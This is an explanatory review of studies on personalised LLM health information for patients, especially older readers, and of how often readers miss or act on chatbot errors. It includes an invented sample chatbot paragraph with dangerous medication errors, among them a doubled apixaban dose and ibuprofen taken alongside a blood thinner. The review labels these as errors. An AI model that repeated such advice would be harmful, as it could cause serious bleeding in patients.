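Many patients want health information written for them personally. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Outlining the Borders for LLM Applications in Patient Education*, surveyed 204 men with prostate cancer, aged 70 on average, who had used a clinic's online course. Most liked the course, but some disliked getting the same material as everyone else and still had questions about their own treatment. The team later built MedEduChat, a chatbot linked to the patient's health record. Consumer products now offer something similar. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, reports that ChatGPT Health let users connect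 apps, wearables and medical records at launch. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that OpenAI has since moved the feature into the main ChatGPT app for eligible iPhone users.

### How a reader's details enter the prompt

An LLM has no information about a reader except what is in its prompt, the text it receives before it writes. Other software usually assembles that prompt in four steps:

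1. It collects details from a form, a health record, a watch or earlier conversations.
2. It selects some of them, since a full record can run to hundreds of pages. Many systems search for the passages most similar to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
3. It joins the selected details to the question and a set of instructions, such as "use the reader's profile to adapt the vocabulary".
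4. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the whole prompt and on patterns from training.

Given a question *x* and the reader's details *u*, the model draws its reply *y* from *p(y|x,u)* instead of *p(y|x)*. Adding *u* changes how likely different replies are, but a basic system has no separate step that checks the finished reply against *u*.

A detail can drop out at any of the four steps. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) points out that safe medicine choices for older people with several conditions depend on facts that users may never mention. Someone asking about a sleeping tablet might not mention that they fell last winter. Details can also be lost after the user has supplied them. For The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*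 (2026), a reporter connected his watch data and medical records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to grade his heart health. Across conversations, the chatbot lost track of his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left his recent blood tests out of its analysis. When he repeated the request, the grade ranged from F to B. His doctor considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. OpenAI could not reproduce the variation, and this was one man's experience with an early version.

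Other mismatches occur when a relevant detail is present but misread. The reporter's resting heart rate jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently, but ChatGPT treated the readings as a clear signal about his health. Summaries written from home sensor data can misrepresent a person's day in a similar way. Old details are also easy to mistake for current ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios about chatbots with long-term memory, includes a user whose migraines have always responded to ibuprofen. The chatbot might recommend it again without checking what else the user now takes, which could be unsafe. Another type of scenario covers advice that was sound when the user received it but is now unsafe because of ageing or a new illness.

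A model can also give advice that suits a typical patient but not the reader. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes cases in which the system applied standard guidance without considering frailty or palliative care. The problem may be widespread. *MedGuardBench* (2026) contains 5,001 scenarios in which a model must judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of general and medical models, so they had barely been using it. The profiles did contain useful information, because models trained to use them scored 12 to 20 percentage points higher than models trained the same way without them.

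Finally, a model may invent a detail to fill a gap. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* gives an example based on a made-up hospital note. The note suggested increasing the patient's metformin, a diabetes medicine, after discharge, but gave no dose. A version of the open model Llama 2 wrote, "You should also increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day." This is a common dose, but no doctor had chosen it for this patient.

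Personal details can even spoil answers to questions that have nothing to do with the reader. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied cases in which a model's most likely answer *ŷ* matches the correct answer *y\** until the user's history enters the prompt:

$$\hat{y}(x)=y^{*}\quad\text{but}\quad\hat{y}(x,u)\neq y^{*}$$

They argue that the history shifts the model's internal state partly along the directions that encode facts, which moves the answer towards what the user has said before. To test whether such errors spread, the team had small LLMs act as learners and question larger LLMs, the teachers, about facts the learners did not know. Learners with a personalised teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average across the teacher-learner pairings. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists. However, the questions covered general knowledge,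 the learners were not people, and the teachers were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so 10.5% is a poor estimate of the effect's size in health answers from a current chatbot.

### Labels for errors in patient summaries

Researchers needed a consistent way to mark mismatches before they could count them. In 2024, *A Data-Centric Approach* introduced a protocol with eleven labels for marking them in summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. Nine labels cover details that the hospital notes do not support: a condition, procedure, medicine, time, location, number, name, word or anything else. The other two cover statements that contradict the notes and statements that contradict general medical knowledge.

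Whether a detail is unsupported or contradicted depends on the notes. Suppose a patient reads in a summary that doctors raised their pacemaker rate to 50. That number is unsupported if the notes give no rate, and contradicted if they give a rate of 40. The earlier aspirin example (81 mg where the notes list 300 mg) is also a contradiction. The researchers wrote these examples to guide the annotators, so none of them is an error that a model made.

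Two final-year medical students then applied the labels to 100 summaries written by versions of Llama 2 and GPT-4. They found 114 errors: 107 unsupported details and seven contradictions. None was a false statement about medicine in general. Unsupported details may be harder for patients to catch than contradictions, because a patient can check a wrong dose against the label on the box but may have nothing to check an invented instruction against.

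The eleven labels do not cover omissions, which the students counted separately. GPT-4 averaged 0.45 labelled errors and 0.82 missing key facts per summary when it was given no example summaries. Both models are now old, and these rates are out of date. Labelling was difficult even for people with medical training who had the notes in front of them. The two students, working independently, marked only 59% of the same errors in the generated summaries.

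The students rated each summary's overall consistency with the notes on a five-point scale that reflected the severity of errors. A summary scored 4 if it had one or two minor errors, 3 if it had one major error, and 1 if it had more than two major errors.

### A worked example with a medicine list

The following reader and text are invented. The reader is 82, weighs 55 kg, and has an irregular heartbeat, anxiety and a painful knee. Her medicine list contains:

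- apixaban, a blood thinner, 2.5 mg twice a day (a reduced dose, because of her age and low weight)
- metoprolol, which slows the heart, 50 mg twice a day
- sertraline, 50 mg once a day for anxiety
- paracetamol, 500 mg when needed for knee pain.

The chatbot has also saved a remark from four years ago, before she started apixaban, that ibuprofen always settled her knee. She asks for a simple explanation of her medicines and what to do about the knee, and receives this paragraph:

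> You take apixaban 5 mg twice a day to prevent clots, and sertraline 50 mg once a day to help you sleep. Keep taking the sertraline after breakfast, as you always do. For your knee, try paracetamol first. Ibuprofen has worked well for you before, so you can add it on bad days.

| In the paragraph | In her details | Source of the mismatch | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg | 2.5 mg | The usual dose overrides hers | Major: doubling the dose raises the risk of bleeding |
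| No metoprolol | 50 mg twice a day | Dropped | Major if she takes the paragraph as a full list, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous |
| Sertraline for sleep | For anxiety | Misread | Minor, unless she skips it when she is sleeping well |
| Sertraline after breakfast, "as you always do" | No time given | Invented | Minor |
| Ibuprofen on bad days | An old remark; she now takes apixaban and sertraline | An old detail treated as current, with no warning | Major: the combination can cause serious bleeding |

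A pharmacist might draw the line between minor and major errors differently. Two of the major errors resemble ones that models have made. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a conversation in which a model didn't warn about bleeding when a patient who used ibuprofen was discussing an antidepressant of the same type as sertraline. In another, about anxiety and palpitations, the model left out an older patient's metoprolol.

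Checking each sentence against the reader's details would catch the errors in the apixaban dose, the reason for sertraline and the breakfast routine. It would miss the omission of metoprolol, because there is no sentence to check. It could also miss the ibuprofen error, because the saved conversation supports the statement that ibuprofen worked before. A test of faithfulness could therefore miss two of the three major errors, and catching them requires separate checks for missing medicines and interactions. The reader herself may be most likely to notice the breakfast mistake, which is the least important.

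The paragraph also looks well tailored, since it names two of her prescribed medicines and her bad knee. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) asks raters whether a reply gives clear next steps that refer to the user's own conditions, medicines or laboratory results. It sensibly rates agreement with medical consensus separately, because a tailored reply can still be dangerous.

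### Personalised summaries of medical research

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand health information better when an LLM writes it for them. The participants were 50 US adults with no medical training. Each read three plain-language summaries that experts had written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. For three other Cochrane reviews, each participant asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the model then wrote a new summary based on the review's abstract and the conversation. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions and rated the text.

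Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

Participants also preferred the personalised summaries on all nine rating scales, including how faithful they seemed to the abstract. However, the ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction). With a sample of 50, a modest true correlation of about 0.35 would still fit the data, but the result is a reason not to judge health text by satisfaction scores.

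The gain in comprehension is hard to attribute to personalisation. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have raised the later scores. Only one of the two conditions included a conversation, and the LLM's summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398. More seriously, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the comprehension questions and told it to include the information needed to work out every correct answer. The questions were meant to be answerable from the expert-written summaries too, but the Cochrane authors did not have them when writing.

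Five participants scored more than one point lower in the personalised condition than with the expert-written summaries, and Chan and colleagues read their chatbot conversations for possible reasons. One person had asked about a review of programmes in childcare settings, which found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, and the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. In another conversation, about two cough medicines, the chatbot emphasised that they were recommended for children over two. The test question was about safety in children under two, and the participant chose the older group. Both replies are close to misleading but accurate text, because they emphasised a plausible detail over the finding that mattered. The five had scored unusually well on the expert-written summaries,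 about 11 out of 12, so some of the fall may be chance.

The results apply poorly to older patients. Participants had a mean age of 37.8, only one was retired, and most had adequate health literacy. They were also the most persistent, since only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished all of them. Chan and colleagues personalised how a finding was explained, but did not use participants' medical histories to decide what applied to them. The experiment therefore did not test whether a summary would be correct about a person's medicines.

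### The factual cost of adding a profile

In a separate test without readers, Chan and colleagues had five models summarise the same abstracts with and without a participant's profile. The profile contained survey answers about education, health, income, use of AI and familiarity with medical topics. An LLM split each summary into single claims. It then sorted them into claims that restated the abstract and claims that added an explanation or background. GPT-5.2 checked the restated claims against the abstract, which gave a faithfulness score, and the added claims against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Factuality was the average score of the added claims:

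$$F_{\text{fact}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{E}}\text{score}(c)$$

Here *ℰ* is the set of added claims. Each claim scores 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not support it.

| Model | Faithfulness, no profile | Faithfulness, with profile | Factuality, no profile | Factuality, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
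| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

When given a profile, the models still restated the abstract fairly well, but the material they added was less well supported. However, GPT-5.2's score for covering the questions participants had asked rose from 0.425 to 0.564.

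The factuality score leaves out claims taken from the abstract, and a true claim scores 0 if none of the five retrieved passages supports it, so a score of 0.509 does not mean that half of a summary is false. The judging seems reasonably reliable, since GPT-5.2's verdicts matched the majority view of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims. Because the score is a share, it also does not show how many claims were added. In a hypothetical example, ten added claims at 0.642 would fall about 3.6 points short of full support, while twenty at 0.509 would fall about 9.8 points short. If profiles lead a model to explain more, the number of unsupported statements can grow much faster than the score falls.

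The comparison also has a problem, because the instructions for summaries without a profile told the model to use only the content of the abstract, and the instructions for summaries with a profile did not. That missing rule could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. In another condition, the researchers added information about a similar participant and required the model to ground its summary only in the abstract, and GPT-5.2 still scored just 0.533 to 0.537. But those instructions also asked for definitions, examples and background where they might help, which encourages the model to add claims. A cleaner experiment would change only the profile.

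The form of the profile also mattered. In one version, GPT-5.2 rewrote the survey answers as a short life story in the participant's voice, and the summarising model worked from the story. Qwen3-4B's summaries reinforced a bias about some group 6.5% of the time when it used the story, but never when it used the plain survey answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced no such summaries with either form. These rates are uncertain because the automated judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

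### Health stories from invented peers

A story about somebody with the same difficulty can persuade a person to try something new, and an LLM can write such a story for each reader. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, tested this with 31 adults aged 61 to 82. Each person named a health habit that they had struggled to start or keep up, and described what got in the way and why it mattered. GPT-4o-mini then worked through three stages:

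1. It classified the kind of support the person needed, such as help with getting started or with returning to a lapsed routine.
2. It chose a strategy from a library of 36, or devised its own if none fitted.
3. It wrote a first-person story of 300 to 375 words, in which a narrator with a similar problem tries the strategy and makes some progress.

For a person who struggled to keep walking regularly, for example, the model chose a "two-day rule" and made it the turning point of the story. Mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next, so if the model misidentifies the reason someone stopped walking, it may choose an unsuitable strategy and then write a convincing story around it.

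Each participant read two personalised stories and two fixed ones, with one humorous and one serious story of each kind. The personalised stories scored 0.58 points higher than the fixed ones for relevance on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.90) and 0.40 points higher for relatability. When asked to pick the most relevant story, 26 of the 31 participants chose a personalised one. Humour made no reliable difference. The gain in relevance is believable but may be inflated, because both fixed stories were about eating habits. A person who wanted to exercise more would probably have found any story about exercise more relevant, even one written for somebody else. A more conservative statistical test found no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

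The researchers presented the stories as posts by older adults in online communities and did not disclose that an LLM had written them. On average, participants rated every type of story above 6 out of 7 for authenticity. Of the 29 whose comments the researchers analysed, only eight explicitly recognised the personalisation. One of them said of a story, "it used my own personal information". Another participant, reading about the two-day rule, thought it might help them start exercising again, but the narrator's success was invented and so was not evidence that the rule works.

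Quan and colleagues warn that a relatable narrator's progress may lend authority to a strategy that does not suit the reader. They add that their safeguards, which included small steps and non-prescriptive language, do not establish clinical safety. They did not measure the accuracy of the stories or any harm from them, or follow participants to see whether they tried the advice.

The survey questions used for personalisation did not specifically ask about diagnoses or medicines, so the model often lacked the information needed to identify a strategy as risky. In one library entry, the narrator learns which bodily sensations are normal, to avoid panic over changes expected with age. This story could reassure a healthy 70-year-old who worries about every ache, but it could also persuade someone with undiagnosed heart failure that their new breathlessness is just age. Quan and colleagues do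 not report that any participant received such a story.

The participants were much closer in age to the readers at risk than the participants in *RELAY* were, and 20 of the 31 had never used an LLM. But they lived independently, almost half had a master's degree, and a researcher was available to help. A frail person reading alone would have less help judging whether a narrator's solution was safe to copy.

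## Experiments on whether readers notice and act on errors

In the risk product, the chance of missing an error, *P(U|E)*, and the chance of then acting on it, *P(A|E,U)*, depend on the reader. To estimate them, researchers show people answers already graded as right or wrong and record what they believe or decide. In the simplest experiments, people judge one finished answer. More realistic experiments let them talk to a chatbot before choosing what to do, which makes it harder to tell at what point an error went unnoticed.

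### Telling wrong answers from right ones

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a simple experiment of this kind. The researchers had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), describes three online tests with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or from one of the two AI groups.

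In the first test, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second test, participants judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their stated willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.00, 3.85 and 3.68 out of 5, respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant.

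The 87% looks like an estimate of *P(U|E)*, but it is probably too high because some participants may have been right to accept a "low-accuracy" answer. An answer went into that group even if one physician rated it accurate and the other three answered "maybe", so some of these answers may have contained no definite error. The four physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know it found no significant difference.

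The comparison with doctors has a different weakness in that some of the HealthTap doctors wrote badly. One question was whether medical marijuana would interact with an elderly person's pacemaker and two blood-pressure medicines. The doctor began the reply with "2 difficulties with: this question" and then corrected the patient's description of pacemakers. Participants rated the doctors' answers as harder to understand than either group of AI answers, so the writing may partly explain the lower validity score.

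Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, reached a more reassuring result. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. There were three exchanges on each of five health problems. Ten of the chatbot's replies were accurate and five were not, by the researchers' own judgement, which no clinician checked. Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether each reply was accurate and whether they would follow it. They responded to the five inaccurate replies as follows:

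| Health problem | Agreed it was accurate | Neutral | Disagreed | Would follow it (average out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 3.75 |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% | 2.87 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% | 3.71 |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% | 2.44 |
| Child with a high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 2.54 |

By comparison, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that the accurate replies were accurate. The headache reply, which attributed the symptoms to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water, misled the most people. In someone over 50, a new headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if not treated quickly. This mistake would therefore be more dangerous for an older reader than for most of the participants.

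The design probably made the errors easier to spot than they would be at home. Denecke and Gabarron did not randomise the order of the scenarios. For each health problem, the inaccurate reply is numbered second of three. If participants saw the replies in that order, they always read an accurate reply about the same problem just before the inaccurate one. Practice may also have helped, since participants did best on the last two inaccurate replies. The errors could also be crude, as in the heartburn reply, which told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn "is never dangerous".

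One way to compare the two studies is to work out how many bad answers a reader's judgement would filter out. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a_w* the share of wrong answers that readers accept and *a_r* the share of right answers that they accept. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,a_w}{p\,a_w+(1-p)\,a_r}$$

Suppose that 44% of answers are wrong, which was GPT-3's low-accuracy share. If readers accepted 87% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, as in Shekar and colleagues' study, 42% of the accepted answers would still be wrong, so the readers' judgement would have made almost no difference. With the average rates from Denecke and Gabarron (23% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones), the figure falls to 19%. Much of this difference is probably due to how obvious the errors were. If newer chatbots make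 fewer crude mistakes, readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch than the one in the heartburn reply.

### Tone, disclaimers and labels

Denecke and Gabarron's chatbot worded some replies confidently and others tentatively, but this made little difference to how confident participants thought the replies sounded. They rated every inaccurate reply between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 7 for sounding confident, and every accurate reply between 4.8 and 5.8, regardless of tone. Participants seem to have judged confidence partly from the content, so tentative wording is a weak warning of bad advice.

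The results for disclaimers were mixed. Between 50% and 89% of participants, depending on the scenario, said they would seek a second opinion after a reply with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after a reply without one. No reply appeared both with and without a disclaimer, and the wording of the disclaimers varied, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

Telling readers who wrote the text may not help much either. In their third test, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an experiment in which 828 people read nutrition texts. Participants often overlooked the stated source, and it rarely changed their judgement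 even when they noticed it.

### Changing a decision after wrong advice

A reader may believe a wrong answer and still act sensibly. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 adults in Germany were each given a description of symptoms in March 2024, written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem themselves, then saw a reply from ChatGPT or a result from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

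Accuracy barely changed after advice from ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after advice from Ada. ChatGPT had limited room to help because LLMs working alone are only somewhat more accurate than laypeople at this task. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports studies with accuracy ranging from 58% to 76% for LLMs and from 47% to 62% for laypeople.

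Thirty-six participants chose correctly at first and then saw wrong advice from ChatGPT. Of these, 22 kept their original choice and 14 (39%) abandoned it. This is close to a direct estimate of how often wrong advice leads to a wrong decision, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%. It also covers only people who chose correctly beforehand, and someone with no idea what to do has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

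When people changed their plans, they usually chose more urgent care. In the ChatGPT group, 13% of participants chose a more urgent option after reading the advice and 4% chose a less urgent one. The share who correctly chose self-care for minor problems fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Participants recognised 91% of emergencies after the advice, up from 68%, but there were too few emergencies for this change to be statistically significant. Bad advice in this experiment usually led to an unnecessary appointment, which is much less harmful than staying at home with a heart attack.

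Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the two tools. One participant was fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent, but became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others trusted a reply more when it referred to details they had entered, such as how long a lump had been there. Personalised text that mentions a reader's own symptoms or tablets could therefore make wrong advice more convincing.

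### Decisions made in conversation with a chatbot

Participants in Kopka's trial read a reply that the researchers had already obtained, but people at home have to write the question themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in a randomised study at the University of Oxford, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung and a common cold. They agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios included unimportant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what to mention.

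Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses in each of the four groups. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it.

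The researchers also gave each model the whole scenario directly. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
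| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the LLM users named a relevant condition, this would mean about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that doctors had marked as red flags.

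None of the LLM groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the correct care. Participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

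For safety, choosing the right care matters more than naming the condition correctly. A person with bleeding around the brain who goes to hospital because they suspect meningitis has still made the right choice. The study is therefore good evidence that these chatbots failed to help people decide what care to seek, but weaker evidence that they led to more dangerous decisions than an ordinary web search would have.

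### Where the conversations went wrong

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when researchers supplied the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. When the models did name one, participants left it out of their own answers roughly half the time or more.

The models often suggested a relevant condition alongside others. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so participants were not much better at picking out the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random.

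To find out why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant with the gallstones scenario who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, though the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones. Bickmore and colleagues also saw users leave out necessary information with voice assistants in 2018.

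The models also misled people who had given them enough information. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused its response on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number, although the study took place in the UK.

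In one example, two people described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room with an over-the-counter painkiller. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

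The messages were nearly identical, but only the second said that the headache began suddenly, which doctors treat as a warning sign. A doctor who heard the first description would probably have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o gave its advice without asking, so the participant had no way of knowing that this detail mattered.

Some participants did catch mistakes. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant guided it to the right answer. Another participant seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it later. Others made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

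Testing with real people is slow, so developers often have a second LLM play the patient. When Bean and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients also did not reliably predict how hard it was for people. Simulated patients would be a poor substitute for frail older people in these tests.

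### Older readers and readers with low health literacy

The Oxford researchers recruited groups that matched the UK adult population, so the data should include older people. They broke the results down by sex, but their article doesn't give results by age. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel of people paid to take part in studies, which probably includes few people with dementia or very poor sight.

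Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between age and trust in the chatbot's advice (*p* = 0.33). This is weak evidence about older people because only 19 of the 115 participants were 55 or older, and the researchers had set out to recruit people no older than 65.

Their analysis also tested overall trust, which is different from the ability to spot errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that younger readers rate their trust in right answers at 5.5 out of 7 and in wrong answers at 3, while older readers rate theirs at 5 and 4. Over ten right answers and five wrong ones, both groups average 4.67, so a test of average trust would show no difference between them. But the older readers would be much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. To detect that, researchers would have to test whether the gap in trust between right and wrong answers changes with age.

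The same problem affects the result for health literacy, which also showed no significant link with trust. In addition, participants rated their own literacy, and only six of the 115 said they were not confident in understanding health information.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 74 older and 56 younger adults, but it used moral dilemmas instead of health advice. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in AI. The older participants were more confident in their own judgements, even though they scored lower on every cognitive test except vocabulary. Only 12% of the older group had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so any difference between them could come from inexperience as much as from age.

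The other experiments have even less to offer on this question. Shekar's participants were mainly between 18 and 49, and Kopka's averaged about 31. No published experiment seems to have given older and younger people the same wrong health answers and compared how many each group caught. Low health literacy is a similar gap, and a worrying one. Among US adults aged 50 and over, people with inadequate health literacy had more than twice the odds of using ChatGPT for medical advice, as Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) found in *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*

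Older people might be better or worse than younger people at noticing errors. Kopka's interviewees often checked advice against their own past illnesses, and an older person has more of these to draw on. But this habit could mislead someone whose new breathlessness feels like the asthma they have had for years. Memory problems would make it harder to weigh several possible diagnoses, which the Oxford participants already did poorly.

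### Would newer chatbots do better?

The models in these experiments are old. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, and the Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that the company had since phased out the model tested at Oxford and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. According to OpenAI's data, these models are also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

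Independent evidence supports the claim that answers have improved. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* tested 12 models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. Three versions of GPT-5 each handled at least 39% of the cases correctly, compared with at most 15% for GPT-4o. The cases came from errors that LLMs had already made, so they are much harder than everyday questions. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But the test involved no human users, and the Oxford participants did badly with models that could already identify the relevant conditions. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the Oxford study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, argues that the main obstacle was "interaction with people" rather than medical knowledge.

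Follow-up questions address that problem more directly. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), researchers built a chatbot that looks for missing context, and people in the US tried it on their own health questions. It asked specific clarifying questions in 96% of conversations, while an ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question 90% of the time. A question about how the headache started might well have changed GPT-4o's advice to the first Oxford participant, but it would not have helped the participants who received the right suggestion and left it out of their answer. A person with memory loss may also be unable to say when a symptom began without help from someone who lives with them.

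Another objection is that the participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford University, noted that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A real patient can feel where the pain is and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, so the experiment may make chatbots look worse than they are. But a real patient may also be frightened, feverish or in too much pain to type a careful description. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed a large collection of real health chats and found at least one of the same faults. Users sometimes left out context without meaning to, which could lead to misleading replies.

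Repeating the Oxford experiment with 2026 models would settle more than these arguments can, but nobody appears to have done it. Research on follow-up questions continues, though still with young participants. *Is That Clear?*, a November 2026 experiment on the effects of clarifying questions, enrolled 180 people, the oldest of whom was 48. Of these, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI, so the group may be more careful than the average user. Mahdi plans further studies in other languages and over longer periods.

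## Older people living with error-prone summaries at home

In most experiments, people see a few answers in one sitting. A person who gets a summary every morning sees dozens from the same system, learns what mistakes it tends to make, and may start to read it differently. Only studies lasting weeks or months can show these changes. Such studies are few and small, and the most detailed one follows a single family.

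### Ninety summaries for a mother and son

Li and colleagues set up their system in the apartment of a healthy, independent 81-year-old woman who lives alone with her dog in a US retirement community. Her only son, aged 51, lives about 20 minutes away and usually phones on Sundays. Both wanted light reassurance, mainly that she had got up safely each morning. For three months in mid-2026 they received a daily summary, which the system produced in five steps:

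1. A watch recorded her heart rate, breathing and steps, while 33 home sensors picked up movement, opened doors and drawers, and the use of appliances such as the microwave.
2. Software turned each reading into a plain sentence giving the sensor and the time.
3. A group of LLM agents selected the relevant records and wrote short sections on her activity, her health and her use of the devices.
4. A researcher read the result and held it back if it was clearly invalid.
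5. The woman had about an hour to delete sentences or stop the summary. If she did nothing, it went to her son in full.

The system delivered a summary on 90 of 93 days. She opened the page on 96% of those days, and her son opened it on 90%. The researchers interviewed them separately, every week or two at first, and adjusted the system in response.

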